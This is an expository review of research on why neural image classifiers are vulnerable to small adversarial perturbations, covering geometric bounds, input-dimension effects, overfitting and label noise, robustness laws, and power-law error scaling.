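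But high dimension does not force a classifier to make errors. One of the three designs used squared units, which make its decision boundary an ellipsoid. The network classifies every point correctly if all 500 coefficients of the ellipsoid lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, they all did, and the network had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, most were outside the range. The network made no errors on 20 million random points because the effects of these coefficients cancelled out there, but an attacker could find the directions in which they did not cancel.

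We can also conclude little about real images from the theorem. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average $\ell_2$ distance of 6.59 from the digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. The network is therefore far more vulnerable than its error rate and the geometry of the digits require.

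### A bound for any classifier, and its escape clause

The two-sphere theorem needs a classifier that makes errors. Shafahi and colleagues proved a result that covers perfect classifiers too. An image with $n$ values between 0 and 1 is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. Suppose that a classifier assigns some class at most half the cube's volume. Let $U$ be the peak density of that class, where a density of 1 everywhere means that its images spread evenly over the cube. Then the classifier mislabels a random image from the class, or a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length at most $\varepsilon$ changes its label, with probability at least

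$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The printed theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.

The proof uses the same argument as the painted globe example. The regions with other labels fill at least half the cube, so nearly every point is within $\varepsilon$ of them. The points farther away are safe, but their total volume is at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$. Since the density of the class never exceeds $U$, the share of its images that are safe is at most $U$ times that volume.

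For a class that spreads evenly over the cube, $U = 1$, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the bound is $1 - 0.043/6.28$, or 99.3%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation of length 1 could change every value by 4.6 of 255 grey levels. Two random points in the cube are typically 22.6 apart, so almost every image in such a class would be very close to one that the classifier mislabels.

If the class is confined to a slightly smaller cube, with sides $1/1.01$ times as long, its density must rise by a factor of 1.01 for each dimension, so $U = 1.01^{3072}$, or about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the bound is $1 - 1.9 \times 10^{13} \times 0.0069$, or about minus 130 billion, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative. The bound becomes positive only near $\varepsilon = 3$. If the class uses half the range of each value, the bound is uninformative up to about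 $\varepsilon = 26$, which is longer than the typical distance between two random points. The same formula applies to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and at the usual sizes, such as 8/255, it is uninformative even for $U = 1$.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) developed this exception into a theory in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. An image is safe from perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ only if it lies inside its label's region, at least $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is close to its boundary. Reducing a ball's radius from 1 to 0.99 in 3,072 dimensions leaves about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of its volume. A robust classifier can therefore exist only if nearly all the images of at least one class lie in an exponentially small part of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localised, to avoid confusion with concentration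 of measure.

Localisation alone isn't enough for robustness, since two classes could occupy the same small region. But if the regions are also more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier can be robust by giving every point within $\varepsilon$ of a region that region's label. Pal and colleagues illustrate this on a sphere. One class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point, with a density that grows without limit towards that point, while the other spreads evenly over the rest. Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no useful limit here because the density has no maximum. A flat boundary around the small cap separates the classes, and a perturbation of 0.01 can push only a tenth of the cap's images across it. The two sets of theorems are consistent because they describe different data. Pal and colleagues prove only that a robust classifier exists, not that training would find it.

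Localised images can also have adversarial examples. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a theorem by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi about images that a smooth generator produces from Gaussian random numbers. Every classifier of these images has adversarial examples, even if the images fill very little of the cube.

Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that the data matter more than the dimension. They proved that enlarging MNIST digits, by replacing each pixel with a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels, leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged if the $\ell_2$ size of the attack grows by a factor of $b$, as the image's $\ell_2$ norm does. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's experiment on enlarged digits. Shafahi and colleagues also compared networks for CIFAR-10 with networks for MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56. Both problems have ten classes and almost the same dimension (3,072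 and 3,136), but the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attributed this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which spread over more of the space.

### Gradients that grow with the image

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues attributed adversarial vulnerability to the classifiers rather than the data. A sharper photograph contains at least as much information as a blurred one, so higher resolution should make classification easier.

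Their argument begins with a single unit that computes a weighted sum of all $d$ inputs. Designers usually give the initial weights a variance of $1/d$, so that the output stays the same size however many inputs there are. Each weight then has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ can shift every input by $\varepsilon$, and the weighted shifts add up to a change of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ in the output. This corrects the calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues, who held the average weight fixed and so had the effect growing in proportion to $d$.

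Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient grows as $\sqrt{d}$ at initialisation in nearly all standard feedforward ReLU networks, whether fully connected or convolutional and whatever their depth. The logits stay the same size, so the estimated $\ell_\infty$ margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. Enlarging an image from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels multiplies $d$ by 64 and the gradient norm by 8. The theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

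To see whether training removes the effect, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. They trained similar convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size, but the average gradient norm still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. The networks also became more vulnerable to PGD perturbations with a fixed $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.08% of the pixel range.

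This experiment separates the two arguments well because copied pixels add no information. A network could average each block of copies and be exactly as robust as on the small image. The extra vulnerability must therefore come from the networks that ordinary training produces, not from any limit set by the data.

Adversarial training with PGD weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it, although accuracy began to fall at about that point. The trained networks achieved the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every size, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 × 32. On photographs with real fine detail, from a 12-class version of ImageNet at 256 × 256, adversarially trained networks achieved a better trade-off than on reduced copies, so extra pixels can help a network that has learned to keep its gradients small.

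In a companion experiment on CIFAR-10 networks, the average gradient norm predicted vulnerability almost exactly, whatever the training method. But small gradients did not carry over well to new images. During training, gradient norms fell on the training images and rose on the test images, and the difference between them grew as $\sqrt{d}$. The researchers suggested that, away from the training points, gradients may return towards the large values they had at initialisation.

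### The same pictures at four resolutions

Copying pixels is artificial, and comparing MNIST with ImageNet changes the subject of the pictures as well as their size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by shrinking large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They used three datasets: VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 AI-generated images, where the task is to identify which of ten generators made each image.

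The experiments used 192 networks in all. These were versions of three convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) and of a classifier built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Each was trained in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, on JPEG-compressed images and on denoised images.

To measure localisation, they fitted the smallest box around each class's images, with its sides aligned to the main directions in which those images vary. They defined localisation as $\lambda = -\ln(\text{volume})/n$, so $e^{-\lambda}$ is the geometric average of the box's side lengths. On VegSeed, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 to 2.91 at 96 × 96. They could not test higher resolutions because the method needs more images per class than there are values in an image. Even at these sizes, they had to create at least 30,000 altered copies per class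 by flipping, rotating and cropping the originals.

For the attacks, they found the smallest mean squared change that fooled a network on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. The table gives the square root of this figure for the most robust network at each resolution, as a typical change per value.

| Dataset | Average side of class box, 32 × 32 | Average side of class box, 96 × 96 | Change for 90% success, 64 × 64 (of 255 grey levels) | Change for 90% success, 400 × 400 (of 255 grey levels) |
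|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.45 | 0.05 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| ResynthDB | 0.28 | 0.07 | 2.2 | about 0.45 |

The classes became more localised as resolution rose, yet attacks became easier. The localisation figures rule out Shafahi and colleagues' bound as an explanation. With $\lambda = 0.80$, the bound is vacuous unless the mean squared change exceeds about 0.25, which means changing a typical pixel by half its full range. The actual attacks needed a mean squared change of less than 0.001. But localisation does not show that robust classifiers exist for these images, because the classes must also be far enough apart. Nobody has a practical way to measure that separation for photographs.

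The attack figures fit the gradient argument only loosely. If the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient does not depend on image size, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem implies, the required perturbation keeps the same $\ell_2$ length while the number of values rises 39-fold. The mean squared change should then fall 39-fold. For the most robust networks, it fell about 15-fold on VegSeed, 6-fold on Food-30 and 23-fold on ResynthDB. For undefended networks on Food-30 and ResynthDB, the drop ranged from about 7-fold to about 130-fold. This spread among networks trained on the same pictures suggests that the choice of classifier matters a great deal. But the theorem describes networks at initialisation, whereas these networks had already been trained on other images, and the team did not report the networks' gradients.

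CLIP resizes every image to 224 × 224, so the number of inputs to the CLIP-based classifiers never changed. Even so, the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended version on Food-30 fell from $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6.1 \times 10^{-7}$. The number of inputs therefore can't be the whole cause, and the finer detail in the sharper images may also play a part.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the geometric theorem to targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label. If every label occupies at least some fixed share of the cube, reaching a particular one adds only a fixed length to the perturbation, which becomes negligible for large images. In the experiments, targeted attacks on VegSeed needed on average 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones at 64 × 64, and 2.3 times at 400 × 400. On ResynthDB the ratio rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9. The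 theorem relies on the same limit on density that the localisation results contradict, so it can't explain even the cases that match it. The researchers left open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks is mainly responsible.

### How much of the input space a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured a different dimension, that of the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They argued that if this set extends in nearly every direction of the input space, any image will be close to it.

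To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence in the class passed 90%. They then calculated the participation ratio, the effective number of directions in which the samples vary. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with no robustness, and about 10 for natural images of one class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for natural images.

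A simple model shows why the set's dimension could matter. Suppose the set is an ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of the cube's $D$ directions. Each of the other $D - d$ directions adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid. With $D = 3{,}072$, these directions add about 509 in total when $d = 20$, but only 2 when $d = 3{,}060$. The directions within the ellipsoid may add more, depending on its size.

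The researchers tested this idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 8/255 varied widely. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, with average participation ratios as low as about 250, and these sets were further from random noise. Samples from most of the sets looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the deer class had a participation ratio of 80, and its samples looked like deer.

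The sampling method weakens the causal claim. A fragile network becomes confident after a short climb, so the sample stays close to the noise it started from, and random noise varies in all 3,072 directions. A robust network needs a longer climb, which gives the samples more room to become alike. The samples' high dimension may therefore be partly a result of the short distance it is supposed to explain. Steep gradients would produce the same pattern, because they shorten the climb. The correlation also does not directly support concentration of measure, since all 18 networks classify the same images in the same 3,072-dimensional space and still differ greatly in robustness.

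## Overfitting: too little data, memorised noise and excess capacity

Because networks with the same inputs can differ greatly in robustness, part of the cause must be what each network learned. The oldest explanation of this kind is overfitting, in which a model fits accidental details of its training examples and then makes errors on inputs those examples did not cover.

### Pockets that the data never reached

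Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial inputs make up a set of extremely low probability. Test images almost never fall into it, so accuracy on them stays high. But the set is dense, so nearly every test image has an adversarial input close to it.

Tanay and Griffin described a classifier of this kind. It labels irrational numbers correctly as positive or negative but mislabels rational numbers. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes every test, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any test point. They then asked why a deep network would learn such a strange rule. The hypothesis includes no mechanism that would create the pockets.

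Overfitting could explain why small perturbations fool classifiers. A network with more capacity than its task requires can fit the training images in many ways, and the images do not determine how it labels the space between them. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that, if overfitting were the cause, these labels should differ from one network to the next. But adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half of MNIST can fool a network trained on the other half, and different models often choose the same wrong class. Szegedy and colleagues had already concluded from their transfer results that overfitting to one model or training set was not the full explanation.

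The objection holds for errors that are random and specific to one network. It is weaker if all networks trained on a task overfit in the same way because the training set they share is too small or contains wrong labels.

### Too few examples for a robust rule

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem in which one training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but not a robust one. Each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input $x$ is a fixed pattern $\theta$ multiplied by $y$, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of its $d$ values. The pattern has Euclidean length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry has size 1. The standard deviation $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. With noise that large, each value is only weak evidence of the label, so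 a classifier has to combine all of them.

A linear classifier whose weights are the one training input multiplied by its label has, with high probability, an error rate of at most 1% on unperturbed inputs. If the weights are instead an average of such products, keeping the error that low against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, unless $\varepsilon$ is very small. No method can manage with far fewer, because with less than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any learning algorithm has an expected error of almost one half under attack, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

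Suppose that $d = 3{,}072$, as for a CIFAR-10 image, that every entry of the pattern is $+1$ or $-1$, and that $\sigma = 3.7$. The weights learned from one example have an average size of about 3 instead of 1, because they consist mostly of noise. On clean inputs this noise largely cancels, and the classifier errs about once in 10,000 times. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change by the sign of its weight makes the effects of all the weights add up, including the noise, so a perturbation of size 0.33 changes the label of a typical input. A classifier that used the true pattern as its weights would withstand a perturbation of almost 1. To withstand 0.5, the classifier must average about 3 examples. For an input the size of an ImageNet photograph, with $\sigma$ raised in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, a classifier learned from one example withstands only 0.13, and withstanding 0.5 takes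 about 19 examples. The number of examples needed grows as $\sqrt{d}$, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

The proof also partly explains why attacks transfer between models. An attacker can use the training set alone to compute a single shift that makes the two classes indistinguishable to any learner that has seen only those examples. The same perturbation therefore fools every learning algorithm given that training set, and it works on a constant fraction of new inputs. This partly answers Goodfellow and colleagues' objection, because too little data can give different models the same weakness. However, attacks also transfer between networks trained on separate examples, which the proof does not cover.

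The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model, every input value is either $+1$ or $-1$, much as MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for a robust rule as well. Linear classifiers can't round. They can resist only much smaller perturbations, and even for those they need on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples. When Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed thresholding layer at the front of their MNIST networks, the networks needed significantly less data to become robust, but on CIFAR-10 the layer made no significant difference.

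Their experiments with adversarial training fit the theory. A CIFAR-10 network learned to label its training images correctly even under attack. On test images, its clean accuracy was about 87% but its robust accuracy was only 47%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalise. For SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

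These results explain why robustness is hard to learn from a small dataset, but they do not show that more data would make ordinary networks robust. On the two-sphere problem, a network trained on 50 million points still had errors close to typical inputs. Schmidt and colleagues noted that this problem has only one unknown and conjectured that the choice of model, not a lack of information, made it hard.

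### Memorised wrong labels

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found wrongly labelled images in the standard datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ordinary training continues until the network fits almost every training label, including wrong ones. The network then misclassifies the images whose wrong labels it has memorised, so any correctly classified image close to one of them has an adversarial example.

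Memorising a small fraction of wrong labels can leave most images close to a misclassified one. Suppose that 100 small balls of equal probability cover all the images, that each ball contains images of only one class, and that 1% of training labels are wrong. With 100,000 training images, each ball holds about 1,000, and the chance that a given ball contains no wrong label is about $0.99^{1000}$, or 0.004%. If the classifier memorises the wrong labels, almost every test image is therefore within one ball's diameter of a misclassified training image. Accuracy on clean test images can still be nearly perfect, because the misclassified regions around those training images may be tiny.

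Sanyal and colleagues proved a theorem for data that fall into such balls. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, extended it to all data confined to a bounded region, with balls that may contain both classes. Let $\eta$ be the share of flipped labels and $N$ the smallest number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ that cover the data. Suppose the number of training examples satisfies

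$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4, meaning that at least a quarter of inputs have a point within distance $\rho$ that the classifier mislabels. For 100 balls, 1% noise and $\delta = 0.01$, the guarantee requires about 790,000 training examples.

For real images, $N$ is far larger. Paleka and Sanyal estimated that their theorem would need about $10^{784}$ training images for MNIST at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.2 on the 0–1 scale. They also proved that no theorem that covers all classifiers and all data could need much less. On a sphere in $d$ dimensions, a classifier can fit $1.01^d$ noisy examples, or about 19 trillion for $d = 3{,}072$, and still leave almost every input safe. It does this by confining each memorised mistake to a tiny region.

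In practice, label noise can make a network vulnerable with far less data. Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training images by adding Gaussian noise to one MNIST zero and one MNIST one. They flipped a share of the labels, trained a four-layer network until it fitted every label, and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 64/255 on the 0–1 scale. With a noise variance of 1, over a range of flip rates, error on clean test images stayed near zero while error under attack jumped. With much less image noise, the training images were so alike that the network could not memorise the flipped labels, and it remained robust. In the network's last hidden layer, most of the adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training images of the opposite class, as the explanation predicts.

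The contrast with the theorem suggests that networks spread each memorised mistake much more widely than they need to. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a line in a plane. One classifier gives each wrong label to a tiny interval of the line. Another gives it to a T-shaped region whose narrow stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide head hangs over the neighbouring points. Both fit the training labels and are accurate on the line, but moving a neighbouring point slightly off the line fools only the second. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that networks behave more like the second, because a network's output varies less between images that never need to be told apart in real data.

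This explains how label noise makes a network worse, but the best evidence suggests that it mostly does not explain the vulnerability of ordinary networks. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that human annotators had relabelled, with wrong labels on about 9% and 40% of the images respectively. They compared these networks with others trained on the original labels and on labels with the same amount of random noise. On both datasets, random noise was more harmful than human mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. The annotators' mistakes fell more often on unusual images, which have few other images near them that a memorised mistake could make vulnerable. The far rarer mistakes in the original labels are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of ordinary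 networks' vulnerability.

Sanyal and colleagues likewise concluded that their own explanation was incomplete, because removing wrong labels is not enough to make networks robust. They also proposed that training tends to produce boundaries too simple to stay far from every group of images. In one test, they trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then added up its logits within each broad class. This network resisted attacks better at every perturbation size than one trained directly on the broad classes, though both had seen the same images.

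Adversarial training reduces memorisation but does not prevent it. In one experiment with random labels on 15% of MNIST's training images, an ordinary network fitted all of the training labels. A network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.3 on the 0–1 scale got 997 wrong, 994 of them randomised. If the experiment used all 60,000 training images, about 9,000 had random labels, so the second network still fitted nearly 90% of them. Adversarially trained networks also failed to learn rare but correctly labelled images, and then misclassified similar images in the test set. This may be part of the reason adversarial training lowers accuracy.

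### Accurate predictions with dangerous weights

Large models often fit noisy data perfectly, a warning sign in classical statistics, and still predict well. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Hao and Zhang (2024) proved in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that models overfitted in this way can predict well on clean inputs but fail badly under adversarial attack.

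They studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. The true weights are moderate, so the true rule is robust, but the training outputs contain random noise. With more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit the training outputs exactly, and the fitted model uses the shortest, $\hat\theta$. A perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $\alpha$ can shift the prediction by up to $\alpha\lVert\hat\theta\rVert_2$. As the number of examples grows, the average squared error on clean inputs falls to zero while the error under attack grows without limit. This result holds under the conditions for benign overfitting, provided the noise is not too small.

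A model can memorise noise with little effect on its ordinary predictions and still be easy to attack, because it stores the noise in directions where the inputs hardly vary. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples whose outputs contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the inputs have a million minor directions, each with a variance of one millionth. The model can match the noise exactly by giving these directions weights with a combined length of about 10. A new input is almost at right angles to every training input in these directions, so the stored noise typically changes its prediction by only about 0.01. An attacker who aligns a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 0.1 with these weights can shift the prediction by about 1. The geometry resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries.

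A perfect fit does damage only when the outputs contain noise. Without noise, the fitted weights are a projection of the true ones, so they can't be longer, and the model stays robust. Ridge regression penalises long weight vectors, but Hao and Zhang proved that, under some further conditions, no strength of penalty makes both the clean error and the error under attack small. They obtained similar results for two-layer networks in the lazy regime, in which training barely moves the weights and the network behaves like a linear model.

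Other theorems describe overfitting that harms neither accuracy nor robustness, but they concern adversarial training. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy training data and still come close to the lowest possible error, both on clean inputs and under moderate attacks.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, reached a similar result for a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. In their model, one patch carries a signal $\mu$ that depends on the class, and the rest contain Gaussian noise. Let $S$ be the signal-to-noise ratio, $d$ the number of values per patch and $\tau$ the largest $\ell_2$ change that the attacker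 can make to a patch. With enough data and a small enough $\tau$, adversarial training drives the loss on attacked training images close to zero, and the test errors satisfy

$$\text{clean error} \le e^{-C d S^2}, \qquad \text{error under attack} \le e^{-C d S^2 (1-\tau/\lVert\mu\rVert)^2}$$

where $C$ is a constant. If the attacker can change each patch by half the length of the signal, the second exponent is a quarter of the first. A limit of one in 100 million on the clean error then becomes a limit of one in 100 under attack. Moderate perturbations also keep the network from learning where to attend, so that it behaves like a linear model, and still larger ones ruin generalisation.

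This is consistent with Hao and Zhang. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the noise is in the irrelevant patches and every training label is correct, so the network has no wrong labels to memorise. Training also penalises the directions that an attacker would use. Together, the theorems show that the danger arises in ordinary training on noisy labels. They do not establish how much of that danger remains in deep classifiers whose training labels are nearly all correct.

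### Why a smooth fit needs more parameters

If excess capacity caused adversarial examples, smaller networks should be safer. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result that points the other way. It concerns the Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change per unit of $\ell_2$ distance. A model that fits $n$ noisy examples with $d$ values each, using $p$ parameters, and fits them more closely than the noise level allows an honest prediction to do, must have

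$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ examples, but then $L$ is at least of order $\sqrt{d}$, or about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. Keeping $L$ constant takes about $nd$ parameters, $d$ times as many.

The proof is a counting argument. By concentration of measure, a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ is nearly constant over most of a space of high dimension $d$. If it outputs $+1$ on some inputs and $-1$ on others, one of the two sets has a probability below about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that a given function fits $n$ random labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit well only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

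Bubeck and Sellke compared this with the adversarially trained MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues. Robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. If the digits have an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion for ImageNet, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke called these comparisons highly speculative, and the rough agreement depends on ignoring the constants. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates the law with an explicit factor of 1/512. For an MNIST network with 200,000 parameters, the proven minimum for $L$ is then below 0.03, even if the effective dimension is the full 784 pixels and the remaining constants equal 1.

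*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to noisy data without concentration of measure. But every version of the law gives only a lower bound on $L$, so a model with enough parameters to be smooth may still be steep, as Hao and Zhang's regression model is. As they argue, their theorem refutes the hope that large models which overfit benignly would also be robust, but it does not refute the law.

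The Lipschitz constant $L$ measures the steepest slope anywhere, so a large $L$ doesn't mean that most images are vulnerable. Bubeck and Sellke pointed out that a function can fit all its training data and still have an exponentially small average squared gradient. Their law therefore gives a minimum number of parameters for smoothness everywhere, but not the distance from a typical photograph to an error. It also doesn't apply if training ends before the model begins to fit the noise.

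### Overfitting during adversarial training

Stopping early helps adversarially trained networks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps reducing the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images. This effect, called robust overfitting, is unusual in deep learning, where long training rarely harms clean accuracy much. For a CIFAR-10 network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 128/255 on the 0–1 scale, stopping early reduced the test error under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a hint of this effect in 2014. While they trained a maxout network adversarially, its error on clean validation images stayed flat but its error on attacked ones did not, so they used the error on attacked images to decide when to stop.

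Robust overfitting can't be the origin of adversarial examples, because ordinary networks never go through adversarial training and are far more vulnerable than networks that do. Even in the example above, early stopping removed less than a tenth of the errors under attack. Robust overfitting is consistent, however, with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robustness is harder to generalise from limited data than accuracy is.

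### More data and larger models

Bubeck and Sellke cite several experimental studies in which larger networks gained more in robustness than in clean accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that excess capacity is the cause of vulnerability to small perturbations. The best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 47% in 2018, and one network that Salvatore and colleagues tested in 2026 reached 71%. Training methods also changed over those years, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale.

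Scale without adversarial training has not had the same benefit. CLIP learned from a massive collection of captioned images, and small perturbations still fool it. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that CLIP matches strongly to descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", starting from random noise as in their other experiments. The samples varied in more than 135,000 effective directions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The result was the same when the description was a string of random letters. The short climb from noise may inflate the figures for CLIP, as it may for the smaller networks, but they give no sign that a much larger training set narrowed the range of images CLIP accepts.

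## Prediction uncertainty: near-ties between the top two classes

If you shuffle the labels of a training set, a network can only memorise them. Cubuk and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST with shuffled labels until it had memorised every one, then attacked it on the same training images. As the perturbation grew, the network's adversarial error rose in almost the same way as in networks trained on the true labels. The cause of this growth therefore can't depend on a network's ability to generalise.

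"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples" attributes this vulnerability to an inherent uncertainty in the network's predictions. Uncertainty here means only that the gap $\Delta_{12}$ between the two highest logits is small. On many inputs these logits are nearly equal, so a small perturbation reverses their order. A gap of 0.1, for example, makes the top class only about 1.1 times as probable as the runner-up.

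### The power law

Cubuk and colleagues measured adversarial error over a wide range of perturbation sizes and found that, for small $\varepsilon$, it follows a power law:

$$\text{adversarial error} \approx A\,\varepsilon^{B}$$

The constant $A$ sets the overall level of error, and the exponent $B$ sets how fast the error grows. Doubling $\varepsilon$ doubles the error if $B = 1$ and quadruples it if $B = 2$. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope $B$.

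They tested the law on very different classifiers. For ImageNet, they used several well-known designs, including Inception v3, ResNet and NASNet-A, along with adversarially trained versions of two of them. For MNIST, they generated thousands of networks at random. Some were fully connected, with one to four hidden layers of 30 to 2,000 units, and others were simple convolutional networks. They also included a linear classifier. For CIFAR-10, they used a 32-layer ResNet with a clean accuracy of 92.6%.

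| Classifiers | Attack | Exponent $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet networks, standard and adversarially trained | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| MNIST networks and linear classifier | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | FGSM | 0.99 |
| MNIST network with shuffled labels | FGSM | 1.2 |
| MNIST fully connected network | FGSM, $\ell_2$ version | 1.1 |
| MNIST fully connected network | PGD, 20 steps | 1.3 |
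| ImageNet networks | Step towards the least likely class | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks | Step towards the least likely class | 1.8 to 2.5 |

The error was roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$ for attacks that raise the loss on the correct class. Stepping towards the least likely class instead roughly doubled the exponent of $\varepsilon$, while changing the network or dataset affected it much less.

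Cubuk and colleagues called this behaviour universal, but the exponents agree only approximately. Increasing $\varepsilon$ tenfold multiplies the error by about 8 if $B = 0.9$ and by about 20 if $B = 1.3$.

### Below and above a fifth of a grey level

At an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.2 on the 0–255 scale, FGSM caused an adversarial error of 10 to 25% in every ImageNet network. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores only whole grey levels and would round this change away, so the attack works only if the attacker can feed unrounded numbers to the network.

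The error can't stay proportional to $\varepsilon$ for long, because it would reach 100% somewhere between $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 2$. Instead, it levels off. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, cite FGSM error rates of around 63 to 69% on ImageNet for perturbation sizes from 2 to 32, so making the perturbation 16 times as large changed the error rate by only about 6 percentage points.

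Cubuk and colleagues suggested that small and large perturbations cause errors by different mechanisms. Small perturbations mostly swap the top class for the runner-up, and the error follows the power law. With large perturbations, the error hardly depends on $\varepsilon$.

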